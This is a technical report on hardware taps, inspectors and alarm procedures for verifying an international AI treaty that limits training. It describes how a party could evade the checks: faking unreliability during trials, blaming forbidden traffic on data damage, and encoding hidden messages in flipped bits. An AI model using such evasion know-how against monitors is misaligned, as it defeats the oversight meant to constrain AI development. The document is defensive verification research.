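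Even with these additions, internal taps would probably stay below the 5% ceiling in Cankaya's research note if the parties kept samples only briefly. Together with storage taps, they would often exceed the preferred 1%. These estimates exclude copper taps, for which Cankaya gives no price.

The bandwidth limits that Scher and Thiergart proposed could be simpler than taps for units that the Prover declares as serving users only, because they need no recordings, labels or replay. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments with AI chips in which such limits distinguished training from inference, and cites a prototype by Amodo that applies them to individual server trays. The limits are of no use on links where the treaty permits training.

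## Making, installing and operating taps at treaty scale

A treaty among the main AI powers would cover many sites at once, so it depends on how many parts factories can make as well as what each part costs. In his research note, Cankaya estimates the worldwide demand for internal taps. He starts from Epoch AI's estimate that the world's AI chips are equivalent to about 15 million H100s and will reach about 100 million by 2027. If the stock grows steadily from April 2026 and reaches that level at the end of 2027, it would be equivalent to roughly 25 million H100s in October 2026.

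Fifteen million chips make up 58,600 units of 256 chips each. At one optical switch per unit, they would need 58,600 switches, but Cankaya's totals include 390,600, the number for 100 million chips. The table covers both chip counts, using his parts list for each unit.

| Component | 15 million chips | 100 million chips | Production or sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitters | 19 million | 125 million | About 67 million a year for China Mobile alone |
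| Receivers for storage taps | 3.8 million | 25 million | 42 million signal processors for fast optical links in 2024 |
| FPGAs | 230,000 to 410,000 | 1.6 to 2.7 million | Probably a few million a year |
| Twin transceivers, if operators must replace theirs | 19 million | 125 million | 49 million of this speed forecast for 2026 |
| Optical switches | 58,600 | 390,600 | About 10,000 in 2023, over 50,000 forecast for 2029 |

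Optical switches are the scarcest part. Even the smaller case needs more of them than the industry expects to make in 2029, and the larger case needs almost eight years of output at that rate. DR4 links have four fibers in each direction, and if each unit therefore needs four switches, the totals rise to 234,000 and 1.6 million.

These comparisons may be too pessimistic. Cankaya concludes that low demand limits production more than manufacturing difficulty does. During 2025, the research firm Cignal AI raised its forecast for the 2029 market by about 40%, to more than $2.5 billion. That is about $50,000 per switch if the market is 50,000 switches. The sampler needs a simpler device that connects one of 256 fibers to a receiver and costs $10,000 to $15,000, so forecasts for the larger switches are a poor guide to how many of the simpler devices factories could make.

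Transceivers are a problem mainly where operators have installed multimode fiber. Manufacturers shipped more than 20 million transceivers with speeds of 400 or 800 gigabits per second in 2024. A forecast from November 2025 put 2026 output at 49 million 800-gigabit modules and 22 million faster ones. Replacing transceivers for 15 million chips would use 38% of the 800-gigabit modules forecast for 2026, and replacing them for 100 million chips would use two and a half years of output at that rate. Cankaya writes that supply already falls short of demand, so a retrofit would compete with new data centers for the same parts. A treaty that slowed data center construction would ease the shortage.

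FPGAs would be scarce only in the larger case, which needs about a year's production. Custom chips could replace them at that volume, but the people making them would then know what the chips were for, which FPGAs are partly meant to prevent.

The larger case probably overstates demand for every part. An H100-equivalent measures computing power, and newer chips have much more computing power per network link. Cankaya notes that link speeds are growing more slowly than computing power, so a stock equivalent to 100 million H100s would have fewer links than 100 million actual H100s.

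Edge taps need far fewer parts. If 200,000 chips need 150 FPGAs, 15 million chips would need 11,250 and 100 million would need 75,000. Tripling the processors in each tap and adding a standby would raise these numbers to 67,500 and 450,000. The smaller number is a few percent of a year's production. These figures leave out sites that train a model together, where a single petabit link would need 2,500 FPGAs.

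Money seems a smaller obstacle than supply. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, summarized by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that the initial verification hardware for a US–China agreement would cost single-digit billions of dollars. His estimate isn't specifically about taps, but Cankaya's unit costs give a similar total of $3.5 billion to $5 billion for storage taps and sampling between units for 15 million chips, provided that operators could keep their transceivers.

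### Which taps come first

Cankaya expects a phased rollout, starting with edge taps because they need few parts and give the Verifier the most information for the money. Storage taps would follow within months if urgent, or within about a year otherwise. Sampling on the compute fabric would take several years, or less in an emergency, while manufacturers expanded production of optical switches and transceivers. Taps on copper links, which need custom chips, would probably come last.

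Only the edge taps clearly meet the requirement in Cankaya's later overview that deployment take weeks or months. For the first year or more, a Prover could therefore train a forbidden model inside a site even if its edge taps worked perfectly. The treaty would need another way to prevent this until the internal taps were ready.

One interim measure is to unplug the fibers between units. An isolated unit can still serve users, but its 256 H100s would need about 12 years to repeat the Llama 3.1 405B training run, at the speed assumed earlier. Inspectors can see whether the sockets are empty, and the measure requires no new hardware. But the operator would also have to stop permitted training, and might need to rearrange how it serves its largest models. Scher and Thiergart propose a milder version of this measure, which limits bandwidth instead.

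Unplugging works less well on hardware that connects more chips together. A Google pod could repeat the Llama run in about 18 days without exchanging data with other pods. To prevent that, the operator would have to divide the pod into smaller groups or switch off most of it.

Switching off a whole site gives the strongest assurance, but it is expensive. A building that draws almost no power can't be training a large model, and the other side can check this with power meters and heat measurements. By the earlier estimate, a fully used site with 200,000 chips earns about $52 million a day, so closing it for a month would cost about $1.6 billion, several times the cost of the most expensive internal taps. Governments might accept this for unopened sites or sites that only do training, but probably not for a site that hospitals and companies use every day.

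Kokotajlo's plan includes a more drastic shutdown. If the agreement collapsed, the parties would destroy the data centers built since it began. Otherwise they would resume the race with 10 or even 100 times as much computing power as before, and the delay would have made the race faster.

### Installing taps in a working data center

In his overview, Cankaya leaves open how to install the taps securely and how to supply them with power. But the requirements in the earlier sections imply most of the work:

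1. Both sides trace every cable that crosses the planned boundary and agree on a map. The map includes spare fibers and management ports.
2. Technicians measure the light on each link, clean or repair the weak ones, and replace transceivers where a splitter would leave too little light.
3. They install the taps one link at a time while inspectors from both sides watch.
4. The operator wipes the chips' memory and the servers' drives, then reloads models and data over the tapped links.
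5. Both sides test the system before the agreement treats any alarm as evidence.

The fourth step matters because a model already in the building would never have passed through a tap. The site's central storage may hold too much data to erase, so the Prover would instead have to declare its contents and give the Verifier hashes of them.

At the edge, the operator should be able to avoid most downtime. Data centers have spare links, so technicians can work on one link while the others carry its traffic. The Verifier gains little until every link has a tap.

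Internal links take much more labor. Suppose a crew needs 15 minutes to cut a link, join the splitter to the fiber and measure the result. A unit with 256 outgoing links would take one crew 64 hours. A site with 200,000 chips has about 200,000 such links, which would take 100 crews about two months at eight hours a day. Equipping 15 million chips would take nearly 1,900 crews a full year, and each crew would need observers from both sides. If each link has four fibers to join, 15 minutes may not be enough.

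The unit could keep serving users during this work because serving them doesn't require its links to other units. A training run across many units would have to stop, so the best time to install the splitters is before a run begins.

Splitters with ordinary plugs would be faster to install but would lose more light. Plugging a splitter into an existing patch panel would avoid two fused joints but add one connector. With the four-connector cabling in Nvidia's design and a 90/10 splitter, the margin would fall from 0.80 to 0.55 dB, just above the level Cankaya considers unworkable. Plug-in splitters may be acceptable on links where measurements show plenty of spare light.

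Specifying suitable equipment when ordering a data center is much cheaper than retrofitting it. Cankaya estimates that retrofitting single-mode transceivers costs about ten times as much as ordering them from the start. A buyer who plans ahead pays only the price difference between multimode and single-mode fiber and transceivers. An operator who retrofits has already paid for the multimode parts, must buy a full set of single-mode parts, and loses working time during the exchange. The builder could also leave space and power for the taps and run all outgoing fibers through one room.

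If Epoch AI's forecast is right, 85 million of the 100 million H100-equivalents expected by 2027 did not exist when Cankaya wrote. Governments could therefore avoid most later retrofits by requiring new sites to use single-mode fiber on at least one level of the network. They could do this without a treaty, and operators would lose little if no treaty followed.

### Tests that both sides accept

The two sides need to test different things. The Verifier should send known files through every link and check that the expected hashes arrive. It should also check that unplugging a cable or cutting the power to a tap triggers an alarm. The Prover should confirm that its copy of the tap's output is complete and that the tap delays traffic no more than agreed. Both sides should then practice the whole procedure, from a random challenge to the verification cluster's result.

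A trial period in which mismatches had no diplomatic consequences would show how often equipment fails without tampering. But the Prover could make its equipment look unreliable during the trial so that later failures attract less attention. The parties could guard against this by also measuring failure rates on identical equipment outside the Prover's control.

Commissioning has gone badly in arms control before. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, the United States installed a large X-ray scanner at the gate of a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk. In March 1990, after a dispute over how to operate it, the Soviet side moved missiles out of the factory without letting the inspectors scan them. The two governments had agreed on the scanner in principle but had not settled the details of using it.

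### Inspectors on site

Votkinsk is also the best-known precedent for keeping inspectors at a rival's facility for years. American inspectors arrived in 1988, and Soviet inspectors went to a plant in Magna, Utah. Each side could station up to 30 people. The inspectors patrolled the perimeter and checked vehicles large enough to carry a missile, but they did not work inside the production buildings. START, the nuclear arms treaty the two countries signed in 1991, continued this monitoring at Votkinsk to count mobile long-range missiles leaving the factory. The monitoring ended when START expired in December 2009.

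Edge taps follow the same idea by monitoring what leaves a data center and mostly ignoring what happens inside. The arrangement at the missile factory lasted about 21 years and outlived the Soviet Union, so permanent monitoring of a rival's most sensitive industry is at least politically possible. But a model is much easier to smuggle out, because it fits on a pocket-sized drive, while a missile needs a large truck and only a few left the factory at a time. Inspectors at a data center therefore also have to know what people do inside.

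Cankaya's overview divides this work into continuous monitoring and occasional inspection. Both sides would continuously monitor the building's outer perimeter, the taps' cabling, who enters or leaves, and which devices they touch. In the occasional inspections, they would examine random samples of splitters, seals and sensors, and check who made each installed device. No inspection would make a foreign chip trustworthy, so the inspectors' main job is to confirm that the right devices are in the right places.

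Repairs would probably take up most of the inspectors' time. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 training, a site with 200,000 chips would have about 96 interruptions a day. If each required half an hour of work on the hardware, inspectors would have to watch 48 hours of repairs a day, enough work for six people from each side. Many interruptions need only a restart, but cables, power supplies and cooling also need maintenance, so a permanent team about the size of the one at Votkinsk seems reasonable for a site this large. At 30 inspectors per site, 75 such sites would need 2,250 inspectors, and the same number of chips spread over smaller sites would need more.

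The other side's inspectors could delay urgent repairs even if they behaved perfectly. An operator with a failed cooling pump cannot wait for a delegation to arrive, so the treaty would have to let emergency work begin on camera and have inspectors check it afterward. Spare taps should already be on site in a jointly guarded store. At the failure rate assumed earlier for edge taps, the site would use about 15 spares a year, plus replacements for any taps that inspectors took away for teardown.

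### Updates and changes to the network

Operators constantly add servers and change cables. Every new link across the boundary would need a tap before it carried traffic, and every removed link would have to come off the agreed map. The simplest way to handle faults is to install taps on spare links from the start, so that the operator can switch to them without asking anyone. Planned changes could follow a notice period.

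A tap built for 400 gigabits a second can't read a link that runs at 800, so taps must be replaced whenever links are upgraded to a higher speed. The treaty could require operators to delay an upgrade until a suitable tap is available, but this would let the Verifier hold back a rival's industry by being slow to supply one.

Software changes can make honest records fail verification. If an operator installs a new version of its networking program that divides answers into frames differently, the tap records the new frames correctly, but the Prover's old rules for rebuilding traffic no longer reproduce them. The Prover would need to log when each version went into use and keep the old versions for as long as the Verifier could challenge the traffic they produced. Changes to the taps themselves need more caution. Technicians could change one tap at a time while its standby carried the traffic,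 then repeat the acceptance test on that link.

All of this requires people on both sides who can make decisions quickly. Kokotajlo wants a relationship like the one between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Second World War, when their staffs coordinated constantly without fully trusting each other. He imagines hundreds of officials in each government in regular contact. Operating the taps would require something closer to that than to a signing ceremony and annual meetings.

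### Deciding what an alarm means

A failed check may result from cheating, but it can also result from a flipped bit, a broken disk, a software error, or an inspection program that misclassifies an unusual case. Cankaya's overview cites the mistaken assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning about acting on ambiguous technical evidence.

Even very reliable equipment produces false alarms at this scale. Suppose a 100,000-chip site loses or damages one frame in ten million, and each hash covers 150 frames:

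- share of hashes that fail: 150 / 10,000,000 = 0.0015%
- false alarms at 3,000 challenges a day: 0.045, or about one every 22 days
- 150 such sites, with 15 million chips: nearly seven false alarms a day

If every alarm led to a public accusation, the agreement would soon collapse. Governments would also stop taking alarms seriously, so they might not respond to one caused by a real violation.

But a treaty that excused every failure would protect cheaters. The Prover could answer each challenge to forbidden traffic by claiming that the data were damaged. If the forbidden share were also 0.0015%, or about 130,000 requests a day, failures at the site would rise from 1.4 to 2.7 a month. One month would be too short to tell these rates apart. After a year, the Verifier would have about 33 failures instead of the expected 16. Chance alone would produce at least that many in only about one year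 in 5,000.

A single unexplained failure proves almost nothing, but a high failure rate over many months can be strong evidence of cheating, provided the parties agree on the normal rate in advance and the Prover can't inflate it. Requiring two copies of all stored data would help, because the Prover would then have to claim that both copies had failed.

The cluster could resolve some innocent failures without diplomacy. If one bit of the stored traffic has flipped, the cluster can flip each bit in turn, hash the result and look for a match. A group of 150 frames of 200 bytes contains 240,000 bits, and one of the SHA-3 circuits described earlier could try them all in under two seconds. A match shows that the stored data differ from the recorded traffic by exactly one bit. The parties would still have to limit how often they accepted this explanation, because the position of a flipped bit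 could carry a message of almost 18 bits.

Cankaya proposes escalating disclosures for failures that remain unexplained, but the parties would need to work out the steps. A sensible procedure might begin by repeating the check with the second copy of the data, which reveals nothing new. Next, the Verifier could challenge neighboring hashes and other data from the same disk, since a broken disk usually damages more than one record. The Prover could then hand over repair logs and let both sides take the disk or tap to a laboratory. A small group of people, agreed in advance, would look at the disputed conversation only as the last step.

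Each stage needs a deadline, or a Prover could delay the investigation until it no longer mattered. The treaty must also specify what happens if the evidence is still ambiguous at the end. One option is to treat the case as unproven but require more challenges at that site for a year, which would be a small burden for an honest Prover and would make repeated excuses risky. Under START, a joint commission of the two countries handled disputes of this kind, so that technical questions did not immediately become public accusations.

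### What engineers have built

Commercial taps are the most mature part of the system. Besides the stock exchange equipment described earlier, Cankaya's overview mentions a passive probe from the American company Subsentio, which helps telecommunications companies carry out legally ordered surveillance. About 100 US providers use it. This shows that a government can get taps into many private networks, though these networks are subject to its own laws.

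| Function | What exists | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Capturing traffic | Commercial taps, including 60 devices at the German stock exchange | A product that hashes the traffic for a distrustful Verifier |
| Removing hidden messages | NetWarden, on a repurposed 100-gigabit switch | A version with fixed circuits in an FPGA |
| The complete edge device | A slow simulation in Python | Any hardware |
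| Splitters on fast links | Corning's laboratory tests | Long trials in a working AI cluster |
| Limiting bandwidth between servers | A prototype by Amodo Design | Deployment at a large site |
| Wiping memory | Early experiments by Amodo Design | A test against an operator who tries to cheat |
| Exact replay | Cankaya's emulator for one small model | Speed, and support for large models |
| Jamming while listening | Demonstrations with ordinary radios | A demonstration around AI racks |

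The emulator is the newest of these and makes progress on one of the hardest problems in the scheme. Cankaya reports that it reproduced an AI chip's rounding exactly for Qwen3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. The checking machine doesn't need the same chip if it has a record of the order in which the original chip added its numbers. He describes the program as a proof of concept that he has not optimized for speed.

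A more modest public system, Kimi's Vendor Verifier, already tests whether companies that host the Chinese model Kimi run it faithfully. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* says this works only because the model's weights are open, so anyone can run the model locally and compare the answers. It would not help with a secret model.

### The people and programs behind the designs

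Amodo Design does most of the hardware work that Cankaya mentions, and Cankaya says the firm is hiring more engineers. It has published a technical comparison of taps, covering their effects on light, reliability and delay. Its tests of passive splitting matter more than most of the paper studies because the storage and compute taps in the rollout plan depend on them.

MIRI's Technical Governance Team publishes Cankaya's overview and the survey of physical routes around the taps. Oxford's AI Governance Initiative lists the gateway paper by Cankaya and colleagues. These programs have mostly produced designs and calculations so far. Cankaya thinks an FPGA-based active warden is the engineering project most ready to start, and that a small demonstration for a site that only serves users could use off-the-shelf parts.

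The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, initiated a workshop on treaty verification in Berkeley. About 40 people from companies, universities, think tanks and nonprofits met for two days. They mostly agreed on a minimum system in which the Prover declares its work and the Verifier checks it with devices outside the chips and an isolated verification cluster. They also discussed whether demonstrations should use programmable network cards, which are easier to work with, or FPGAs, which are more secure. When Cankaya wrote his report the following week, the participants were still planning the demonstrations.

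He described the field as tiny and short of people, money and coordination. The participants found a small but growing AI safety community in mainland China, but essentially no one there working on treaty verification. Chinese engineers would have to inspect, attack and accept any device that their government allowed into its data centers, so their absence from the field could delay an agreement even if Western laboratories finished a working tap soon.

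Kokotajlo wants hardware companies to create divisions for verification devices and to build retrofit kits for sites that only serve users. Cankaya also hopes for commercial demand, for example from customers who want proof that a provider ran the model they paid for. Such a market could pay for factories and trained installers before any treaty existed. But a customer who wants to check one provider doesn't need a device that can withstand a hostile government, so the security work would probably still need public or charitable funding.
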